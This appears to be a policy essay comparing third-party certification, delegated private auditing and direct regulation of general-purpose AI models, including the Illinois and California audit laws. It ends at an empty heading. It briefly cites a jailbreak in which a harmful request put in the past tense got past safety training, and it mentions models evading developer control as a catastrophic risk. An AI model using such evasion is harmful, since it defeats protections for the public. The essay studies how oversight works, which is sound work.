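# Third-party certification of general-purpose AI models: what outside auditors can check, what they cannot, and how it compares with direct regulation

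## What certification is, and the three ways to have an AI model checked

In third-party certification of AI models, an independent body examines a model or its developer and formally states that it meets specified requirements. Outside examiners have long checked food suppliers, makers of consumer goods and companies that publish accounts, but mostly not AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that outsiders examine AI systems less rigorously than any of the other three.

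A government that wants to change this has three options. It can check models itself, it can license private bodies to check and certify them, or it can make a public technical standard legally binding and punish developers who don't meet it. Connecticut began to try licensing in 2026. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay critical of the idea, reports that the state's new AI law sets up a pilot in which a state department may approve up to five "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), the usual American name for such bodies.

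Auditors check general-purpose AI models, such as the model behind a chatbot, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, defines them similarly. Such a model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and fits into a variety of "downstream" systems. *Recital 97*, in the Act's preamble, distinguishes the trained model from an AI system, which is what people use once someone has added an interface, instructions and other software to the model. One model can be part of a tutoring app, a programming tool and a hospital's records software at the same time. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind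 the best.

### Why a boiler is easier

A boiler's one job is to hold steam under pressure, and the rules for building one concern things an inspector can measure. For example, the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which the Wisconsin Legislature reproduces among the state's rules, has a separate provision for flat plate more than half an inch thick welded to other pressure parts. An inspector can tell whether the provision applies by using a gauge.

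Medical devices are more complicated, but they too have a stated use. A tester can check, for example, whether an insulin pump delivers the right dose. European product safety law relies heavily on this "intended purpose", which the AI Act defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. CEE Legal Matters, a legal news site, points out that the concept is hard to apply to a system like ChatGPT, which has no specific purpose.

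When a model has no stated use, the list of things to test has no natural end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the diversity of possible uses makes it very difficult to design pre-release tests that anticipate every way a model can fail. It gives the example of researchers who got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A tester who had tried the same request only in the present tense would have passed the model.

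Certifiers also lack agreed measures. In *AI Certification*, Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body see no need for new certification procedures, since the existing ones already handle products that combine hardware and software. But nobody has settled which quantity shows that a model is "robust", what threshold it must reach, or which test should measure it. They argue that certifiers therefore have to assess deep neural networks (the technology of all current chatbots) indirectly, by looking at how a company manages and monitors them. Their standard of proof is an accreditor's, which requires results that two laboratories in two countries could reproduce and compare. A skilled tester may learn a good deal about a model without meeting that standard.

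Cars, aircraft and food each have their own inspectors, but Brundage and colleagues observe that frontier AI is entering many critical sectors at once. A flaw in a general-purpose model can end up in every product that uses the model. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit of a company building on a frontier model would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

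People in AI policy often use these four words loosely, and the differences matter for what a certificate is worth.

An *evaluation* is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in software. In an *audit*, an outsider uses non-public information to check a developer's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. The auditor may run evaluations, read internal documents, interview staff and verify specific claims, such as the amount of computing power the developer reports for a training run.

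ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines *certification* as an independent body's statement that an object fulfils specified requirements. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which draft voluntary standards for worldwide use, wrote it as a common vocabulary for every kind of product check. When a developer makes the same statement about its own product, the term is *declaration*. *Accreditation* is a formal statement that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) names the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the Standards Council of Canada among the bodies that accredit certifiers.

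ISO/IEC 17000 defines a "specified requirement" as a need or expectation that someone has stated, whether in general or detailed terms. A certificate can therefore be valid even if the requirement behind it is weak. Under the standard, the assurance a certificate conveys is also not in itself a contractual or legal guarantee, so a certificate has legal force only if a law or contract gives it that force.

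The standard also separates *verification*, which checks past events or results, from *validation*, which checks whether a claim about a future use is plausible. The difference is large for an AI model. An auditor can verify that a developer ran a set of tests last month and got the scores it published. Judging whether those scores show that the model will be safe for next year's uses requires validation, which is again difficult because the list of uses is open-ended.

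ISO/IEC sorts assessments by who performs them:

- A *first-party* assessment comes from the organisation that provides the object, or that is itself the object. An outside consultant who works on the developer's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party, and so do investors in the object.
- A *second-party* assessment comes from someone with an interest in the object as a user, such as a bank that tests a model before buying access to it.
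- A *third-party* assessment comes from a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

Only the last of these can end in certification. ISO/IEC's examples of second parties include regulators who implement product laws to protect consumers. This surprises most people who meet the terms in AI policy, where "third-party" is commonly used more loosely. Brundage and colleagues, for example, cite testing by British and American government institutes as evidence of what "third-party" assessment can achieve. The looser usage does little harm as long as readers don't take "third-party" to mean "private".

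ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, separately from impartiality, which means objectivity about the outcome. A certifier can therefore be free of the developer's control and still have a financial reason to prefer one outcome.

Certifiers can apply the procedure to different kinds of object. *Product certification* covers the thing itself, such as an AI system and its components. *Management-system certification* covers how an organisation runs its work, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the standard for managing AI. A company with a certified management system may therefore release a model that no certifier has tested. *Certification of persons* covers an individual's competence. A boiler inspector, for example, has to pass a written examination.

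### Black box, grey box, white box

What an auditor can check depends on how much access the developer gives. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe three levels of access using terms from software testing. With *black-box* access, the auditor can send inputs to the model and study the outputs, roughly as a paying customer can. *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. *White-box* access covers the whole model, so the auditor can inspect its weights (the numbers adjusted during training), observe its internal activity while it handles a prompt, and train it further.

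More access lets an auditor run more kinds of test. Sets of test questions and hand-written attacks work on a black box. Next-word probabilities let an auditor steer an automated search for prompts that produce harmful answers. An auditor needs something close to white-box access to trace the mechanism behind a behaviour, or to train the model further and see whether a dormant harmful ability emerges. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access is separate and covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

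Usage has not settled, least of all for the grey box:

- *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts further training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, where Casper and colleagues require more.
- Brundage and colleagues treat the model's written reasoning as grey-box material, although *Expanding External Access* sometimes includes it in the black box.
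- In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has usage logs and prompts but nothing from inside the model at all.

An announcement of a "grey-box audit" is thus hard to interpret until the auditor lists what was available.

### Five questions for three arrangements

Brundage and colleagues observe that safety needs standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do. A government can divide the work of providing these among different parties, and the answers to five questions show which party does what.

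| | Direct regulation | Delegated certification | Mandated open standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the requirement? | The legislature or a public agency | Government sets the outcome; licensed certifiers write the technical criteria | A public agency or standards body writes it in the open; the law makes it binding |
| Who checks it? | State staff, or experts the state appoints | The certifier | The developer first; afterwards the state, or anyone able to run the test |
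| Who pays? | The state, unless the law charges a fee | Typically the developer | The developer for its own tests, the state for its spot checks |
| Who sees the evidence? | The state | The certifier, and government as far as the law obliges the certifier to report | Anyone can read the standard and gather test results; internal files stay with the developer unless the law opens them |
| Who can stop a release? | The state | The certifier, but only where the law makes a certificate a condition of release | Nobody in advance, as a rule; the state can act on a breach |

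The EU uses *direct regulation* for general-purpose models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, may evaluate a model when other information is insufficient or when it is investigating a risk on a European scale. The Commission may appoint independent experts for the evaluation, request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Neither article requires a developer to get permission before release, though a state could also require this under direct regulation.

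Under *delegated certification*, government and private bodies each write part of the requirement. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), an early statement of the idea, proposes that government set the outcomes and license several private regulators, which would compete to sell their services to the companies they oversee. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, from the nonprofit Fathom, the scheme's main advocate in the United States, applies this to AI models. Licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) would turn the government's outcomes into technical criteria and verify models against them. A model that fell below the standard would lose its certificate, and an IVO that lost its independence from industry would lose its licence. Fathom would keep certification voluntary, so a developer that failed or never applied could still release its model. AI Frontiers notes that in the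 current proposals developers would typically both choose and pay their certifier.

American cars show how a *mandated open standard* works. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issues federal safety standards for vehicles, which the law requires it to state in objective terms. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that the manufacturer certifies its own vehicles and must use "reasonable care" in doing so, which in ISO/IEC's vocabulary would be a declaration. No official approves a new model. NHTSA then tests vehicles periodically, under a compliance programme it has run since 1968, and violations can bring civil penalties. The equivalent for AI would be a published test with a pass mark, which a university laboratory could run on a released model without needing a licence.

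The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group of certification experts found that draft AI standards either left open what "responsible" development means or defined it in detail that did not necessarily match public objectives. The group concluded that governments, not standards committees, have to set the aims. This applies to all three columns of the table, because a certifier or a carmaker's engineer can only check against an aim that somebody has chosen.

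Real systems combine features from more than one column. For boilers, a private engineering society writes the safety code and states give it legal force. The inspector may work for a state, a city, a Canadian province or an insurance company that writes boiler policies. The National Board, which keeps a register of boilers built to the code, writes that safety guidelines "do little to protect the public unless they are mandated by law".

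AI legislation also mixes these arrangements. As introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors who report to federal overseers. The EU AI Act combines all three arrangements. For "high-risk" AI systems, the developer either declares conformity itself or goes to a notified body, a certifier designated by a member state, and European standards can supply the technical detail. The Act defines conformity assessment only for these high-risk systems, so a general-purpose model as such cannot be certified under the Act. Its developer answers to the European Commission instead.

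## How delegation to licensed private auditors is meant to work

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed licensed private regulators for AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). That paper used commercial drones as its worked example. The longer *Regulatory Markets*, published in a law journal in 2026, adds an example about frontier models and biological weapons, which shows the design from start to finish.

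### From a public goal to a private test

The government first states the result it wants, without specifying how to achieve it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests that an AI model should not make terrorists or other non-state actors more likely to develop a bioweapon than they already are with existing tools. For other risks, the goal can be a number, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars below that of human drivers.

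Next, the government licenses several private bodies, which can be companies or nonprofits. In the bioweapons example, the government announces when it will start issuing licences and when every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensee. A group of experts then judges whether each applicant's tests justify "high confidence" that skilled attackers could not use the model to make dangerous toxins. The experts decide what counts as high confidence and make the requirement more specific as they learn.

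Each licensee devises its own tests. For bioweapons, these would mostly be red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful help out of a model. Methods could differ a lot between licensees. *Regulatory Markets* describes a hypothetical market with seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one puts cases before a panel resembling a jury. A country that distrusted the panel could license only the other six. A company would choose its regulator partly by where it wanted to sell, so governments would not have to agree on a single world standard.

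The developer chooses a licensee, pays it, and can later switch to another. The licensee may impose requirements and collect fines, which makes it closer to a regulator than to an ordinary certifier. A developer in good standing with its licensee is also in good standing with the government. Licensees are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, since all of them have to achieve the same result.

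Finally, the government checks the licensees. It can examine samples of their work or attack the systems they have approved, and it can suspend or revoke a licence. The threat of revocation is only believable if developers who lose their auditor can go to another one, so Hadfield wants rules that make switching easy.

Hadfield's closest existing comparison is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve those rules. But FINRA has no competitors, and the agency does not judge it by results. Hadfield acknowledges that some scholars think FINRA has become another arm of government.

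The last step is much easier for cars than for bioweapons. A government can compare auditors by counting crashes among their customers, but it cannot wait for an attack to find out which auditor's red-teaming was poor. For rare disasters, government experts have to judge the quality of the tests directly, which is the kind of technical work that delegation was supposed to spare them.

### Compulsory or voluntary

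Hadfield and Clark would require developers to hire a licensed private body. Other proposals keep the licensed bodies but make hiring one voluntary. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats regulatory markets as a structure that can accommodate many policies, from self-governance to government mandates backed by penalties.

Dean Ball, then a fellow at Fathom and later a staff member in the White House science office, proposed an opt-in version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, several private bodies could certify that a developer meets a "heightened standard of care", which would give the developer some protection from lawsuits. The private body would oversee the company as a whole, because developers now update models almost weekly.

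AI Frontiers reports that Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation, and the IVO scheme is the result. An IVO tests models against technical criteria that it wrote itself, so the roles are less separate than Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* suggests when it describes the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities.

### The case for delegating

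The most familiar argument for delegation is that legislatures and agencies are slow, so a test written into law may be out of date before it takes effect. Fathom would require IVOs to revise their standards and methods regularly as the technology develops, so the tests could change while the government's goal stayed the same for years.

The argument from expertise is that private auditors could hire people from the companies that build frontier models, at salaries that governments struggle to match. Hadfield points out that regulators of cars and medical devices could rely on published science, and could buy the product and take it apart. Most knowledge about frontier models, however, is inside a few companies, and academic laboratories cannot afford to reproduce the models.

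Hadfield and Clark emphasize investment most. They think good methods for checking advanced AI mostly don't exist yet and will have to be invented, probably using AI. They cite a 2024 estimate from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory that only 2% of AI research concerned safety. A law requiring every developer to buy checking services would give inventors customers, and investors could then back several competing methods.

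Hadfield and Clark also make a democratic argument, aimed more at industry standards than at state regulators. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, lets a business set its own objectives for matters such as fairness, whereas in a regulatory market elected governments would set them. They think private engineers can reasonably write boiler safety standards because everyone agrees that boilers should not explode, but there is no similar agreement about how much discrimination or economic disruption to accept from AI.

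I find the investment argument the strongest of these for a compulsory scheme, but it is weaker for a voluntary one.

An opt-in scheme has to attract customers for its auditors, which a mandate would guarantee. Fathom is the scheme's main advocate, but its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that panellists at a workshop it held in Paris in February 2026 said industry demand for independent checking was not yet strong enough and venture capital was hesitant.

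Supporters also expect delegation to reduce the government's work. *Regulatory Markets* gives the example of a government that supervises five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. That may hold for businesses that use AI in hiring or banking, but it doesn't hold for frontier models, which only a handful of companies build. Connecticut's pilot alone allows up to five IVOs, so a government could easily end up supervising as many auditors as there are developers.

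### What a voluntary scheme has to offer

Protection from lawsuits is the largest incentive for developers to seek certification. Ball would shield certified developers from tort claims, meaning suits for harm, when a customer misuses their model. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection law would remain. If a fraudster used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could still sue the fraudster, who may be abroad or penniless, but would have little or no claim against the developer. The developer would also have less reason to make fraud difficult. The public would be relying on the certifier's check instead of the lawsuit, and would be worse off if that check were lenient. Connecticut offers developers less protection, since a certificate there helps a company in court without shielding it entirely.

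Fathom also lists insurance coverage as a possible incentive. An insurer might charge a certified developer less, or agree to cover risks it would otherwise refuse. This takes no rights away from victims, and an insurer that has to pay claims has good reason to check whether certification reduces risk. However, the discount reflects only the losses the policy covers, so an insurer has little reason to consider a catastrophe with losses far above the policy's limit. Insurance and legal protection also weaken each other as incentives, because a developer that nobody can sue needs less liability insurance.

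Governments could instead buy only certified models. Clark and Hadfield note that governments already require compliance with some privately written rules as a condition of a contract or permit. A government that bought only certified models could not use uncertified ones, even if they were better for the job. It would also have no leverage over a developer that did not want to sell to it.

A trusted mark burdens the public least. Fathom calls it a "gold standard" seal and predicts a "race to the top", in which developers compete to be safer because customers prefer certified models. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. It analyses a market in which businesses build on a provider's model and bear costs when it is unsafe. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally raises the provider's investment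 in safety. The result depends on the customers bearing the costs. A business that uses a model to answer emails loses nothing if someone else uses the same model to plan an attack, so it has no commercial reason to pay for protection against that.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A seal also loses its value if customers cannot tell a strict certifier from a lax one, which is the main objection to this design. Strict tests cost money, delay releases and sometimes reveal problems. A developer that can choose its auditor therefore has reason to pick the most lenient one, and auditors who want its business have reason to be lenient. AI Frontiers argues that letting developers select and pay their own certifiers is a key design flaw. It would require liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments.

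Under Fathom's plan, states would recognise one another's standards, as they do with driving licences. If every state accepts every other state's certificates, a developer could look for the most lenient state as well as the most lenient auditor.

Hadfield accepts that private regulators will want to please their customers, and considers this partly a benefit because it pushes them to find cheaper and less burdensome methods. She relies on the licence to deter leniency. An auditor that goes easy on developers may win customers for a while, but its market share "drops to zero" if the government finds that it has missed the public goal, and its competitors have a motive to report it. She adds that campaign donations and the prospect of industry jobs expose public regulators to industry influence too, and thinks private regulators are probably no more exposed.

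Hadfield says the integrity of the scheme depends entirely on the state's capacity to regulate the private regulators. *Regulatory Markets* cites credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the approval of Boeing's 737 MAX as cases in which oversight of such intermediaries failed. It concludes that governments would still need robust funding and their own technical experts.

The threat of closing an auditor is weaker when there are few frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three companies could hardly support a competitive market of auditors. If only two auditors survive, closing one would give the other a monopoly, and both auditors know that the government has this reason not to act.

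### Paying auditors to be careful

Even an honest auditor may decide that good tests aren't worth paying for. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this problem as a game between 50 AI companies and 50 private auditors, in which each auditor chooses careful or careless auditing. Careless auditing catches no unsafe companies. Careful auditing costs 1 unit more and, in the main example, catches an unsafe company 60% of the time.

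The companies see how careful their auditor is, then choose to always be safe, always be reckless, or be safe only when the auditor is careful. Pairs of companies race for a large prize. A reckless company saves the cost of safety and moves faster, but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If caught by an auditor, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company. Over time, auditors and companies tend to copy whichever of their peers are doing best.

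Bova and colleagues compared three ways for a government to pay the auditors. *Flat* pay goes to everyone. A *bounty* goes only to auditors who catch unsafe companies. *Vigilant* pay goes to everyone, but the government takes it back from an auditor who let an unsafe company through. With a payment of 1.2 units, their formulas give these profits per auditor:

| How the companies behave | Flat pay: careful / careless | Bounty: careful / careless | Vigilant pay: careful / careless |
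|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Always reckless | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

Flat pay doesn't change auditors' behavior, because a careless auditor always earns more than a careful one. The bounty also fails, though it looks efficient because the government pays only for results. A bounty above about 1.7 units would make care profitable while companies were reckless. But companies that see a careful auditor start to behave, so the auditor has no violations to catch and earns nothing. Auditors then stop investing in care, and companies become reckless again. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system could have the same effect if it gave the best ratings to the auditors who reported the most violations.

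Vigilant pay worked better because it rewards deterrence. In the bottom row, the careful auditor keeps its payment and the careless one loses it, so the payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being careful. In the simulations, careful auditing became common and recklessness fell, but neither change was complete because, as the top row shows, a careless auditor again earns more than a careful one once companies are always safe. Auditors can then relax, and recklessness can return.

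Hadfield's licence resembles vigilant pay because the auditor earns steady fees and loses them if the government finds that it missed something. Both work only if the government can find unsafe companies that the auditor overlooked. Bova and colleagues therefore describe private auditors as a complement to state monitoring.

Private auditors were also compared with a state regulator that was always careful and just as good at catching unsafe companies. The state regulator eliminated recklessness wherever the game counted it as harmful to society. It still scored worse overall than the private auditors because it also slowed companies where the game counted risk-taking as worthwhile, while private auditors tended to give up in those cases.

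That comparison is less favourable to private auditors than it looks. In the basic game, "society" means the companies' combined profits, and harm to anyone else does not count. If skipping precautions makes a company four times as fast, a disaster risk of up to 75% counts as worth taking. Bova and colleagues also ran a version with large harms to outsiders, and found that overregulation was no longer an important concern. Overregulation was the state regulator's main disadvantage, so the case for preferring private auditors is weaker when a disaster could do great harm to the public.

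The game also does not test the objection that companies will shop for lenient auditors, because it assigns each company an auditor. It leaves out collusion too. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to auditors who will judge them favourably, although some might pay for a prestigious auditor instead.

In *Both eyes open*, the journal version, Bova et al. (2024) reran the game with smaller markets. Cutting the number of auditors to about 10 made no difference, but cutting the number of AI companies to about 10 weakened the benefit of paying auditors well.

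## The laws and pledges that call for outside audits

Illinois enacted the first American law that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and the requirement takes effect in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California followed in September with two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to use one. Two members of Congress have drafted a national licensing scheme. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by 31 December 2026, so the first audits may be done under a pledge that is not enforced by law.

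| | Compulsory? | What is checked | Who licenses the auditor | What follows from the result | First date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Yes, for frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance with the Act's framework section, including the developer's own framework | Nobody; the developer chooses, within rules on competence and independence | A published report with redactions; the Attorney General can sue over breaches | 1 January 2028 |
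| California SB 813 (law) | No | Risks of an AI system or model, by methods the auditor proposes | The state's Government Operations Agency | The audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 (law) | Auditors must register; developers have no duty | The auditors' own independence and conduct | The same agency, through a public registry | Removal from the registry or referral to the Attorney General | 1 January 2029 |
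| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year for large frontier developers | Compliance, and whether the developer's framework and safeguards are adequate | A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The Center can refer a case for enforcement | None |
| White House accord (pledge) | No | "Model safety" | Nobody | A committee of the company's board reviews compliance with the accord | 31 December 2026 |

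### Illinois audits compliance

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, each must write, publish and follow a safety framework for "catastrophic risk".

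That term covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes, for example, a model that gives thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice.

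The framework has to address ten topics, including the level of capability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions that then apply, the protection of unreleased weights from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The developer decides how to address each topic. It has to describe its thresholds, for example, but the Act does not set any.

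The yearly audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", the section that contains the framework rules. The auditor therefore checks whether the developer followed the Act and its own framework, and does not have to decide whether a model is safe. The law firm Morrison Foerster reads the provision the same way in its guide for developers, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

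Suppose a developer pledges in its framework to add extra safeguards once a model can guide a trained biologist through every step of making a pathogen. The developer's tests show that its new model can manage most of the steps but not all. An auditor can confirm that the developer ran the tests, that the results were below the threshold, and that the developer followed its framework. The auditor can then report compliance, even if most biologists would have set the threshold lower. The report's recommendations cover how the developer can comply better, and the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

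This is still more than California and New York require of developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. If a company's framework requires a test before every release, an auditor with access to internal records can find out whether staff skip the test when a release is late, but the auditor is still judging the company's processes by what the company intended.

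The same section of the Act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which could bring auditors closer to the question of safety. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section has to consider these statements too. If a developer has announced that its model gives no meaningful help with weapons, the auditor has reason to ask for the evidence. The clause exempts statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an auditor could accept a conclusion that was wrong but honestly reached. How deeply auditors look will depend on the "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" that the Act requires them to follow, few of which exist for frontier AI.

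Anthropic has proposed a more demanding review. *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of the California bill by the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a framework the company published in June 2026. Under that framework, an independent evaluator would examine a developer's risk report and say publicly whether it disagreed with the report's key claims, especially about the overall level of risk. An Illinois auditor may form such a view but has no duty to publish it. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill.

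### How an Illinois audit works

Under the Illinois Act, the developer picks its own auditor, which must have "demonstrated competence" and experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the findings. Illinois does not license auditors or confirm in advance that they meet these conditions. The Act's penalties apply to developers, so an auditor that does careless work mainly risks its reputation.

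The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority. It must also list the auditors, their conflicts of interest and the information they reviewed, and the lead auditor signs it.

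The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. Officials can request access to the report, but the developer's redactions still apply. The Act's public-records exemption mentions unredacted reports in the state's possession, but no clause requires a developer to provide one. The officials who enforce the law may therefore know little more about an audit than the public does.

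An unfavourable report may give the Attorney General evidence that a developer broke its own framework, but it does not stop a release or automatically bring a fine. Breaking the framework is a violation, and so is failing to have an audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first fine could reach about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the rule covers, with revenue just above $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The Act gives members of the public no right to sue, so only the Attorney General can bring a case.

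Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Act was signed on 7 July and takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the audit duty starting on 1 January 2028. Once the Act takes effect, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers or violations. Large developers must also file a statement that identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and pay a share of the state's administrative costs. A company that becomes a large developer after 2028 gets 90 days before the audit duty applies. The Act requires developers to retain an auditor every year but sets no deadline for completing the audit, and the 30 days for publication start only when the developer has the report.

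Developers may eventually meet Illinois's requirements by following federal rules instead. The state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute, but not a voluntary pledge. The substitute must require independent audits and be substantially equivalent to the state's requirements or stricter.

### California creates auditors before it creates a duty

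California legislators tried several times to require audits, but by July 2026 none of these requirements had become law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, would have made large developers hire an auditor every year to assess whether they were following their own safety protocols. The legislature passed SB 53 without this requirement, though Illinois later enacted a similar one. Earlier versions of bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots also contained audit requirements.

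Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026 as chapter 179 of that year's statutes. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, shows that the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating auditors as IVOs. The agency may designate any number of them.

An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. In writing its criteria, the agency has to consider at least these questions:

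- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
- whether it employs or engages people with enough technical expertise;
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest, so that financial relationships do not affect its judgement;
- whether it is independent of the party it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it.

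The conflict-of-interest rule expressly lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses, "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for instance after misrepresentations in an audit report or lapses in cybersecurity.

No one has to hire an IVO. The law expressly does not require an audit before developing, deploying or operating an AI system in the state. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to California's "new audit requirements", which is misleading if readers think the requirements apply to developers.

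The state will learn little about individual models under the law. Each IVO must report once a year to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods, changes to its application details, and changes to its governance and funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to report its audit findings. The law does not provide for a certificate, and it requires the agency to declare that publishing criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system.

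An audit's main legal effect is as evidence in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard "identified" under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could show a jury the audit as evidence that it took care, and the plaintiff could reply that the auditor looked at the wrong risk. This is much weaker than the protection from lawsuits that Ball proposed for certified developers. Victims can still sue, and developers have less incentive to pay for an audit.

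### What the August amendments removed

The early-summer version of SB 813 would have created more of a regulator. The bill was introduced in February 2025, and the Senate approved it 31–7 in January 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the 16 June version would have had a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission write standards for auditors to apply. Its members would have come from large and small AI businesses, academia, civil society, labour, the accountancy board and the Attorney General's office.

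The commission's standards would have had two tiers. A *minimum compliance standard* would have set out what a system needed to meet state law. An *advanced safety standard* would have identified systems that substantially exceeded the minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. Ordinary auditors could have checked systems against the minimum standard, while IVOs, which the committee's analyst called "super-auditors", would have assessed them against the advanced one.

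Under the June draft, an IVO would also have been judged on whether it could verify that a model "has achieved and will maintain" an appropriate level of risk, given the model's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The assessment would then have covered safety itself, including a judgement about future uses, which ISO/IEC calls validation. The enacted law requires only expertise in assessing risks and choosing metrics, and does not define an acceptable level of risk.

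On 24 August the author's amendments removed the commission and both tiers of standards, and added a statement that nobody has to undergo an audit. More amendments followed two days later. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records that the Assembly then passed the bill 67–6 on 30 August, and no senator voted against the final version, although seven had opposed the January version.

The cuts removed half of the IVO design, the part in which government states the result it wants. California now has a procedure for choosing the private bodies, but SB 813 does not specify what result they should test for. Two state-designated IVOs could define "safe" differently, and the agency would have no statutory standard for deciding which was right.

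### The software industry's objections

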